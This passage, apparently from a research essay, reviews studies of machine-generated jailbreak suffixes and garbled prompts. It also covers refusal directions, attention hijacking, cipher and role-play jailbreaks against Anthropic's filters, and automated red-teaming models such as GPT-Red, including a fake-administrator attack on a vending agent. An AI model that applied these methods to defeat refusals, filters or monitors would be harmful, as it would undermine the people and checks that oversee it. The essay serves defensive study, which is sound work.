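Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the parts of such prompts more closely. They had the model Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that would make it write exactly the same continuations. Their main analysis used 208 of these prompts. One ends "forests constitute reliable leaving habitats", and the model continues "for many species of birds and mammals."

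The researchers began by deleting tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts by an average of 2.6 tokens. Almost half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, bits of code or unusual characters, compared with about a quarter of those that remained. The search has to fill all ten token positions, so some of the gibberish is probably filler.

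The last token of a prompt was almost always necessary, and replacing it nearly always ruined the continuation. It was also often the easiest to understand. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the last token and the first word of the continuation went together about as naturally as neighbouring words in ordinary text. "Habitats" followed by "for" is an example. Pythia-6.9B continues whatever text it receives, but a chat service inserts further tokens between the user's message and the answer, so the last word of a prompt may matter less there.

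Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Those with few substitutes acted as keywords, and their substitutes tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Others were fillers, which couldn't be removed without changing the continuation but could be replaced with almost anything. Replacing a filler with an "unknown" marker may still change the continuation even when hundreds of unrelated tokens would not, which may explain why Melamed and colleagues found so few tokens that didn't matter.

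Some replacements had predictable effects. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one prompt turned "the largest city in Arizona" into the largest city in Canada. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, a modest tendency. Shuffling the tokens destroyed almost all resemblance to the original continuation, even when the last token stayed in place, so a reader who finds the keywords still doesn't have the whole message.

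### What the annotators could see

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested whether people could identify the influential tokens. Annotators labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant, and the researchers compared the labels with the number of substitutes each token had. Tokens labelled important had fewer substitutes, with a median of 2. The paper's text gives a median of 15 for tokens labelled unimportant, but its detailed results give 35, and 15 is the median for all tokens together.

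The annotators also agreed with one another reasonably well. In a check on 50 tokens, all four gave the same label 63% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had flipped coins.

However, the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who knew how such prompts work, and they could see the model's continuation as they labelled. Once someone knows that the model wrote about birds and mammals, "forests" and "habitats" are obvious choices. A reviewer who checks a prompt before the model answers can't see the continuation. The experiment shows that experts can partly explain a garbled prompt afterwards, which would be useful when investigating an incident, but not that they could have predicted the result.

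The amount of padding also varied between models. The researchers could shorten 60% to 86% of the prompts for four of the five other models, but only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, whose prompts lost an average of 0.4 tokens out of ten. OLMo-7B-Instruct was the only model in the study trained further to follow instructions, so it most resembled the chat models that jailbreaks target. If other chat models behave the same way, their garbled prompts contain little that a reader could safely ignore.

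### Evidence that much remains opaque

Even when readers can pick out the keywords, the model may be using the string in a way they would not expect. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared garbled and human-written prompts that asked two small OPT models for facts, such as the continent to which a place belongs. One garbled prompt, the place name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", worked better than a sensible sentence about belonging to a continent. On average, garbled prompts produced the right answer 43 to 46% of the time, compared with about 29% for human-written ones. The comparison favours the garbled prompts, because the automated search that produced them used 1,000 example answers for each kind of fact.

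The researchers then measured how far prompts activated the same model units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A simple classifier could identify the prompt type from the activity in any layer. The overlap between types was somewhat higher in the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the difference may shrink further in modern models.

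Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only human-written prompts use a truly linguistic pathway. The evidence for this is thin. Only four units in each model met their definition of being typical of garbled prompts. In the smaller model, those units responded mostly to programming terms and symbols, but in the larger one they also responded to many ordinary words.

All three researchers later worked on *Evil twins are not that evil*, which emphasises what the two kinds of prompt have in common. For example, an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages could be deleted without changing the continuation, and the last word was again the most important. Both findings could be true, since a model could depend on keywords and last words in all text while processing natural and garbled strings through partly different units. So a reviewer can recognise the word "Antarctica"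 without knowing why the string works better than a proper sentence.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, looked for patterns in machine-generated prompts. They searched for 20-token prompts that would make four chat models write chosen sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful texts. On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, and prompts that shared more tokens with the target were no more likely to succeed.

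Other clues were less direct. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the sentences themselves never did. One prompt included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota" among many symbols and fragments, and the model responded that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis. A reader could probably guess that the answer would be about a road in Minnesota, but not which one.

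Cherepanova and Zou also measured how uncertain each token is when the previous one is known. For LLaMA2-7B, the uncertainty was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the garbled prompts and 12.06 for natural ones. By this measure, the garbled prompts are about a fifth of the way from random text to language. But judged by the model's own predictions, they looked as surprising as random strings.

The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token caused more than 70% of the successful ones to fail. That fits with the earlier pruning experiment, in which only about a fifth of the tokens in the Pythia-6.9B prompts were dispensable, so a random deletion would usually hit one that mattered. Natural language has more redundancy, which readers use to guess missing words. A person who understood most of a garbled prompt might still misjudge its effect because they had dismissed one token.

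### Training on garbled instructions

If garbled text contains only accidental quirks of one model, another model should learn nothing from it. The experiments on pictures that look mislabelled rest on this reasoning, and Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*.

Researchers searched for garbled versions of ordinary passages that two small chat models could translate back into plain English, then asked other models questions about them. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so that the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 98% of those questions correctly from the plain passages and 88% from the garbled ones. On simple arithmetic problems, its score fell from 95% to 53%. As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of the plain versions and inserted special characters.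 GPT-4o then scored 61% on the questions about nonexistent things and 25% on the arithmetic, so the garbled versions found by the search contained something useful beyond keywords.

Duan and colleagues next took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, garbled the instructions, left the answers in plain English, and used the pairs to train three models. They trained other copies of the same models on shortened but readable instructions. GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers and preferred those from the models trained on garbled instructions 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The two versions also scored similarly on a collection of standard tests.

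| Average test score (%) by type of training instruction | Plain | Garbled | Random tokens | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 54.7 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0 | 74.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The last column matters because models can learn a good deal from the answers alone. Plain instructions improved Gemma-2-9B's score by only 2.3 points over no instructions, so it means little that garbled instructions matched them. The result for Llama-3-70B is stronger, since garbled instructions gave it almost all of the 13-point benefit of plain ones.

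This supports premise 1 for text, because the garbled strings contain information that models can use well beyond the task they were made for. It is weaker evidence for premise 2. In the picture experiments, the useful signal was too faint for people to see and contradicted the visible content. Here, the search started with the original passage's words in shuffled order, and many of them remained in the final strings. The results became much worse when the researchers excluded those words.

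In one example, the plain sentence says that the stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week. The garbled version includes "stock", "price", "last", "Inc.", "week", "20%" and "GoldMine", scattered among code and invented syllables. A patient reader could reconstruct most of the message but would find no obvious sign of whether the price rose or fell.

The benefit did not extend to mathematics, where training on garbled problems was less effective than training on plain ones. But models trained on garbled problems answered 31.8% of garbled problems correctly, compared with 20.6% for models trained on plain ones. People might also improve with practice, as they did with the static-like pictures, but Duan and colleagues tested only models.

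### Noticing changed words

The largest study with human readers tested whether they notice subtler attacks, which are meant to pass as normal writing. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about short reviews of films and services. Nine attack methods had replaced words in some of the reviews so that a classifier mistook a positive review for a negative one or the reverse.

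Each person judged five altered reviews and five untouched ones, without knowing how many were altered. They suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones, so they were right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the altered reviews they suspected, they found 45% of the changed words. In a separate task, where they were told how many words had changed, they found 52%.

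Participants suspected altered reviews more often when they found the meaning unclear. They suspected 87% of those they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest. Participants with professional-level English caught 65% of the altered reviews, more than native speakers or those with limited English, who both caught fewer than 60%.

The replacements sometimes fooled people as well as the classifier. Readers mislabeled untouched reviews 11% of the time and altered ones 28% of the time. Because there were only two labels and every attack had succeeded, readers who mislabeled an altered review were agreeing with the classifier's supposed mistake. For two of the nine methods, this happened 45% of the time. Such reviews are poor adversarial examples, because an adversarial change must by definition leave people's judgment of the text the same. They also weaken the idea that the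 classifier was reacting to something no reader could perceive.

These figures don't apply directly to jailbreaks. A gibberish suffix would be much easier to notice than a swapped adjective. But the attack methods dated from 2018 to 2021, and a current language model could probably choose less awkward replacements. The participants also knew to look for altered text, and half the text in that part of the study was altered. A reviewer of ordinary traffic sees far fewer attacks and has less reason to be suspicious.

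### Predicting what a prompt will do

No published study appears to have shown people machine-generated prompts and asked them to predict the model's response before seeing it. Researchers usually decide for themselves that a string is unreadable. When Batorski and colleagues had a model write gibberish prompts, they told it that 65 to 90% of the tokens must be gibberish and that a strong reader should conclude "this is not a real language", but they did not check this with readers. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) addresses whether such prompts are "truly uninterpretable", but it studies how models process them rather than how people read them.

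Researchers could run the missing experiment at little cost by showing people the prompt about stars with four possible topics and checking whether they choose the right one more than 25% of the time. They probably would if the other topics were cooking, tax law and football, but the choice of wrong answers would matter as much as it did for images, where people agreed with the network well above chance until the alternatives also suited the picture. In a harder version, people would choose between four questions about stars, or say whether the GoldMine share price went up or down. The results would also depend on who took part. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025), an essay about people who attack models to find their weaknesses, calls on those who interpret language and literature for a living to join in. They would make an interesting comparison group, as would people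 who speak several languages.

Even good scores on such a test might not carry over to jailbreaks. The prompt about stars has to tell the model what to write about, so including the word "stars" would help. A jailbreak suffix follows a request that already states its subject in plain English, so it only has to make the model comply. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work that found fragments of instructions in several languages inside attack strings, so some suffixes may be partly readable. But a suffix could also work without containing any message, and then even a reader who could decipher every garbled prompt about stars would find nothing to understand.

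## How a meaningless suffix changes what a model does

Researchers who examined models' internals found that successful jailbreak suffixes weaken a signal that normally leads to a refusal, partly by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. This matters for premise 1 because a suffix may mean nothing to people even when they can easily understand the signal it changes.

### The refusal direction

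A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list in every layer. Chat services add tokens after the user's message, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the activations at the last of these tokens.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They subtracted one average from the other:

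*v* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ *b*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the list of activations for the *i*-th of *n* harmful prompts, and *b*ⱼ is the list for the *j*-th of *m* harmless ones. The difference, *v*, is the refusal direction. Each layer and each added token gives a slightly different *v*, so the researchers tested each one on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

A difference between two averages doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Arditi and colleagues altered the activations of 13 open chat models as they ran. Removing the part of the activations along *v* largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding *v* made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers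 caution that larger or commercial models may work differently.

### A suffix in two dimensions

Suppose a layer held only two numbers per token, with an average of (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt's refusal reading is the distance its activations extend along *v*:

reading = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

The average harmful prompt has a reading of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8, and the average harmless prompt has a reading of −0.2. A harmful request with activations (5, 3) has a reading of 5.4, so the model would probably refuse it. If an attacker adds a suffix that moves the activations to (3, −2), the reading falls to (9 − 8) / 5 = 0.2, which is close to the harmless average even though the request itself is unchanged.

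The suffix has moved the activations by (−2, −5), which is 5.2 units directly against *v* and 1.4 units at right angles to it. A real layer has thousands of numbers, so a suffix can also move the activations in thousands of directions that don't affect this reading.

Arditi and colleagues observed such a drop in a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave it 128 harmful instructions alone, with a jailbreak suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the instructions appeared alone or with the random suffix. With the jailbreak suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions. Random gibberish therefore isn't enough to cause the drop, though this test covered only one jailbreak suffix and one model.

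### Which suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, using 100 harmful questions and four models. They used 100 suffixes per question for each of the two smaller models (10,000 per model) and one per question for each of the two larger ones. They asked what predicts whether a suffix found for one question also works on another.

Three quantities helped. Refusal connectivity is the question's refusal reading before anyone adds a suffix. Suffix push is how far the suffix lowers that reading, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, these are 5.4, 5.2 and 1.4. (Ball and colleagues don't divide the first two by the length of *v*, but this only changes the scale.)

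The table shows the results of a logistic regression on all three quantities together. A positive number means that a larger value of that quantity is associated with more successful transfer.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.43 | −1.37 | −0.22 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Suffix push | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
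| Orthogonal shift | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

For a question and suffix that are otherwise average, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by about 2.4 on Llama 3.2 and about 12 on Qwen. Push was the strongest predictor of success on three models and second to refusal connectivity on Vicuna. When analysed by itself, push had almost no effect on Vicuna. This may be because a suffix can lower a high reading further, but questions with high readings are also harder to jailbreak, so the two effects cancel unless the analysis separates them.

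These are correlations, and they leave a lot unexplained. The regressions scored between 0.07 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 means the three quantities don't help predict outcomes and 1 means they predict every outcome.

Similarity in meaning between two questions mattered little to whether the same suffix worked on both. If a suffix worked as a message about a subject, one found for a question about fraud should work best on other questions about fraud. On the two larger models, questions one standard deviation more alike had between 0.86 and 1.53 times the odds of sharing a working suffix, and on Llama 2 two measures of similarity showed opposite effects. This is further evidence that a suffix can work without having a meaning related to the request.

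Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2.

### How suffixes take over the last tokens

Activations at one token can affect those at a later token only through attention, which adds up weighted contributions from earlier tokens. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These components normally gave most weight to the harmful instruction, but with the jailbreak suffix they gave most weight to the suffix.

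In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested whether this shift causes the jailbreak. They found 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, using a single harmful request to search for each one, and then tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different groups of later tokens in 1,000 successful attacks. The attacks almost always failed when they blocked the flow to the tokens that the chat service adds before the answer, but only occasionally failed when they blocked the flow to the start of the answer.

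The suffix must do more than get the model to begin with a word such as "Sure" and carry on from there. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the same flow, most attacks still failed.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks, each pair on the same request. They copied the attention results at the added tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most cases, even though the prompt still contained the suffix that had failed. The information reaching those few tokens is therefore necessary for nearly all of these attacks and usually sufficient.

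To measure how much of that information comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score:

*D*(*T*) = (*Y*_T · *Y*) / ‖*Y*‖²

*Y* is everything the last token receives through attention in one layer, and *Y*_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens *T*. The scores of all the groups add up to 1. The suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including historical facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded cooperation. In one example, the harmful request's influence faded from the early layers onwards. The researchers call this attention hijacking.

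Suffixes that worked on more requests generally hijacked attention more strongly. The correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. It persisted even among attempts that the model refused, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of a successful jailbreak.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried suppressing the effect. They reduced the contributions from the user's text to the added tokens, cutting the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This method doesn't require knowing whether a prompt contains a suffix or where the suffix begins. On a set of 1,500 attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the suffixes came from searches against undefended models, and an attacker who searched against the defended models might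 do better.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, links hijacking to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token, commonly a punctuation mark or the marker at the start of a text, that attracts far more attention than its meaning seems to justify. Tokens in jailbreak suffixes also tend to become sinks, and their contributions weaken the refusal signal a little more in each layer. Damping the sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%.

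These experiments help explain why reading a suffix closely may not help. A suffix can work by displacing the request as the model begins its answer, and a token that does this well need not mean anything relevant to a reader.

### Bugs, features and writing styles

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) drew on Ilyas and colleagues' account of image attacks to ask whether suffixes are also features. They used only harmless questions to search for suffixes that would make a model answer in a particular style, either as a poem or point by point. They then added the suffixes to 500 other harmless prompts, to see whether the style carried over, and to 520 harmful ones.

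| Model and style | Harmless prompts answered in that style (%) | Attack success on harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, poem | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, point by point | 86.8 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B, poem | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B, point by point | 88.6 | 88.3 |

The results for Llama 2 are more informative, because Mistral-7B had only weak safety training. A suffix that acts like a request for a list can evidently jailbreak a model that normally refuses. Style alone can't be the reason, since the poem suffix produced its style just as reliably but never produced a jailbreak. The style figures come from human readers. GPT-4's ratings mostly matched theirs, but it found the style in only 38.4% of Mistral's point-by-point answers.

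That experiment shows that a style feature can act as a jailbreak, but not whether ordinary jailbreaks are style features. Zhao, Li and colleagues therefore also searched for suffixes using harmful requests and answers, as an attacker would, and added those suffixes to harmless prompts. Some had a recognisable effect, such as making the model repeat itself or bring in basic programming. Others had no effect that the researchers could identify. They accept that there may be no feature in those cases, or one they failed to recognise.

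The suffixes in the two clearest examples, repetition and programming, were lists of numbers fed directly into the model, which nobody could type into a chat window. The model's final internal state correlated strongly with its state after the suffix alone (above 0.8) and only weakly with its state after the request alone (below 0.3). The suffix had largely displaced the request, much as in the attention experiments.

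*Between the Bars* (2024) offers a compromise, calling these jailbreaks "bugs that induce features" in its subtitle. The suffixes lie far outside the range of text that models normally process, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning, and software can separate the two kinds of prompt by their activations without labelled examples. Yet the changes the suffixes cause in the model are structured enough that the researchers could reproduce some of the effects without a suffix. According to a second version of the paper, the attacks are also similar in meaning to the answers they produce. This doesn't contradict Ball and colleagues, who compared requests with one another, not with answers.

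The compromise fits the evidence better than either simple answer. Premise 1 requires a feature to carry information in ordinary data, and a string unlike anything in the training data can hardly have predicted anything there, though its individual tokens might have. The garbled instructions that Duan and colleagues used did carry information, but they were altered versions of sensible text, whereas a jailbreak suffix has no sensible original whose information it could preserve.

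### Whether all jailbreaks use the same feature

If every jailbreak worked through one internal feature, software could catch new attacks by monitoring that feature. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a feature using 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods, most of them readable. They trained small classifiers, called probes, that take the model's activations at the last token of a prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed.

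When tested only on methods they had seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers then trained new probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing. The probes worked consistently well on unseen methods only for Mistral's model, which had no safety training.

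Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features. They also found that many of these features are non-linear, meaning that a weighted sum of activations doesn't fully capture them. Using a non-linear probe to alter a model's activations changed its compliance rate more than using a linear probe did.

The poor transfer could have another cause. Some attack methods succeed far more often than others (on Mistral's model, the median success rate was 26% and the best exceeded 90%), so a probe can score well by detecting which method an attacker used. This doesn't help on a new method, even if all methods share some deeper feature. The finding also concerns features shared between methods, not whether a single suffix works on many prompts.

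Other studies suggest that the methods differ partly because models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the last token of the whole prompt. They gave models harmless instructions, each followed by a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "no" to "certainly", but strengthening the refusal signal usually left it at "no", even though this makes models refuse harmless instructions.

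In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of human-readable attack. Role-play prompts weakened only the refusal signal, and requests disguised as computer code weakened both. Requests that another model had reworded weakened only the harmfulness signal. The model complied with these even though the refusal signal was active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. In all three cases, the harmfulness signal partly returned while the model was writing its answer, but too late to stop it.

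Chua and colleagues didn't test suffixes, and earlier evidence on them is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that several types of jailbreak lower a model's harmfulness signal by the end of the instruction. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppresses refusal, but they cite a 2023 study in which suffixes barely affected the representation of harmfulness. A suffix may therefore stop a model from refusing a request without much changing its assessment of that request.

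### The pattern and the signal

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tried to describe the internal effect of a suffix using concepts humans understand. They had language models write roughly two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for one concept from those for the other, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. They then measured which concepts changed most in the model's activations when they added a suffix to a harmful request.

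Across three models, the largest changes were towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a system that scores the model's answers. One of the largest in Qwen3-8B was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which fits a prompt that ends in gibberish. These changes were present before the model wrote anything.

Pushing the activations in the opposite direction reduced the average harmfulness of Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random pushes of the same strength reduced it only to 0.377. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random pushes. The models still answered almost all ordinary requests.

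This is good evidence that the named concepts matter, but weaker evidence that they fully describe what a suffix does. All 1,036 pairs came from a list chosen for its relevance to AI safety, so the method could only find concepts that people already had names for. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a strong reading for one concept may be caused by a related concept.

The refusal reading is a useful, non-robust feature, because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary use but a suffix can reverse it. The feature is hardly alien to people, who also judge whether a request is harmful and should be refused. They generally still judge correctly when someone adds gibberish to the end.

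The argument needs premises 1 and 2 to be about the same feature. If they are about the string of tokens, premise 2 is plausible because few people can make sense of the string, but premise 1 is doubtful because many suffixes look more like bugs than anything a model learned from ordinary text. If they are about the internal signal, premise 1 is well supported for the small open models in these studies, but people understand what the signal stands for, which counts against premise 2. A person can't tell from the text alone that the signal has dropped, but software with access to the activations can, and some monitors now rely on this.

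## Which jailbreaks work on current models, and whether people can read them

Most research on the internal workings of jailbreaks uses gibberish suffixes, which a program can produce by the thousand. The attacks that testers use on commercial models usually look different. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 jailbreaks gathered at Anthropic, only two of which use random-looking strings from an automated search. The other 26 contain messages that people can read, although most need decoding first.

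### What the 28 jailbreaks consist of

Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Five came from red-teamers, specialists who attack systems to find their flaws, and eight came from published papers and posts.

Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, the AI filters that Anthropic puts around its stronger models to block dangerous material. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Nobody tested the jailbreaks on human readers, so the table groups them by how readable they seem from their descriptions.

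| Kind of jailbreak | Number | Can a person read it? | Exchanges the filter let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 19 | Once someone decodes it | 52–92% for some complex ciphers, near zero for the rest |
| Role-play, injected instructions or misleading examples | 6 | Yes | Up to 84% for one, near zero for the rest |
| Request split into pieces and partly coded | 1 | With effort | Near zero |
| String from an automated search | 2 | No | 92–100% for one, near zero for the other |

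These rates count every exchange the filter let through, whether or not the answer would have helped an attacker. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the catalogue no longer get past the filter.

The ciphers range from Morse code to invented alphabets. Like text in an unfamiliar language, they have an ordinary meaning, and a reader who decodes them will see a harmful request. An invented cipher usually has to come with a key or instructions for the model to follow it, and a reviewer can use them too. Six of the 19 also make the model disguise its answer, so someone who reads only the answers has to decode them.

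Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Role-play exploits this. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model has a skill, such as reading Morse code, that its safety training didn't cover. In both cases the model uses something it learned from ordinary text, as premise 1 requires. But it responds to the meaning of a request or a story, which people also understand.

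More capable models can follow more ciphers. Opus 4.5 decoded several that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Partly for this reason, the 28 jailbreaks lowered scores on biology tests by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 working at maximum effort. The number of tokens a jailbreak added predicted the loss, but the strangeness of the text did not. Models can therefore follow a growing range of codes that people can't read at sight, though a reviewer with decoding software need not fall behind.

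Ciphers are also hard to keep up over a long task. When the researchers gave an encoded biology task to an AI agent (a model that works through many steps using tools), it decoded the instructions once and did the rest in plain text. Even when they told it to stay in code throughout and showed it examples, it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Anyone following the work would have seen readable passages.

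The most successful attack in the catalogue uses a string with no apparent meaning. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) found that such a string can stop a filter from blocking many different harmful requests, but they still needed a jailbreak written by a person to overcome the model's own refusals. Premise 2 looks right for the string itself, but premise 1 is uncertain because Davies and colleagues leave open why such strings work on new requests.

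Even so, this attack is a poor example of one that defeats human review. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the string misleads the filter without changing the question, so the model can ignore the string and answer normally. A person reviewing the prompt could not interpret the string but could skip it and read the harmful question, which is in plain language.

### People against automated attackers

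Whether future attacks are readable may depend on whether people or programs find them. Simple programs have long been far better than people at finding adversarial examples in image recognition, but this was not true for language models, at least until 2025.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually from tests with a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

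They also held a competition with over 500 participants. It shared 29 scenarios with an automated search, all involving prompt injection against AI agents.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100 |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75 |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69 |

The top row is biased in people's favor because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, while the program had one run at each. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the program did better than two of those three people.

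The program's successful attacks were mostly ordinary sentences, such as a supposed company policy or a note from an event organiser. Many didn't look harmful out of context, and the filters could not have blocked them without also blocking a lot of legitimate text. A reader could easily understand the instructions in such a note, and might still approve them if they believed the organiser wrote it. Review can fail here because the reader doesn't know who wrote the note, not because the note has features people cannot perceive.

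In mid-2025, *AIRTBench* (Landers, 2025) reported that leading AI models solved 49% of prompt injection challenges on average, taking minutes on challenges that typically take people hours or days. A year later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described an OpenAI model trained specifically to attack other models. It trained against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks as the old ones stopped working.

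Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public challenge held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, a model without special training, did about as well as the human participants when it had to write an attack without testing it first. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks, did far better than the human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

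The attacks remained readable as they improved. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote passages that imitated the target's own reasoning, which the target then treated as conclusions it had already reached. It also posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A person could follow each of these tricks, but few people would guess, without seeing it happen, that a model can mistake someone else's text for its own reasoning. So imitated reasoning is a better example of readable text with an unpredictable effect than the remark about cats.

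OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the same challenge, GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time.

Attacks written by people can be universal too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* reports on a competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant. Some strategies worked for many different harmful actions and on several families of models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models succeeded on other models 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

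This transfer supports premise 1 for attacks that people devised and presumably understood. The shared feature may well be a tendency to act on text that looks official, which is useful for most of the documents a model processes.

### What testers report about universal jailbreaks

Developers and government testers say much more about how long a universal jailbreak takes to find than about what it looks like. They have good reason to withhold the text, but without it outsiders cannot check how much a person could read.

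Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of Anthropic's filter. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. According to Davies and colleagues, participants in a later public test spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and one of them used a fully universal jailbreak.

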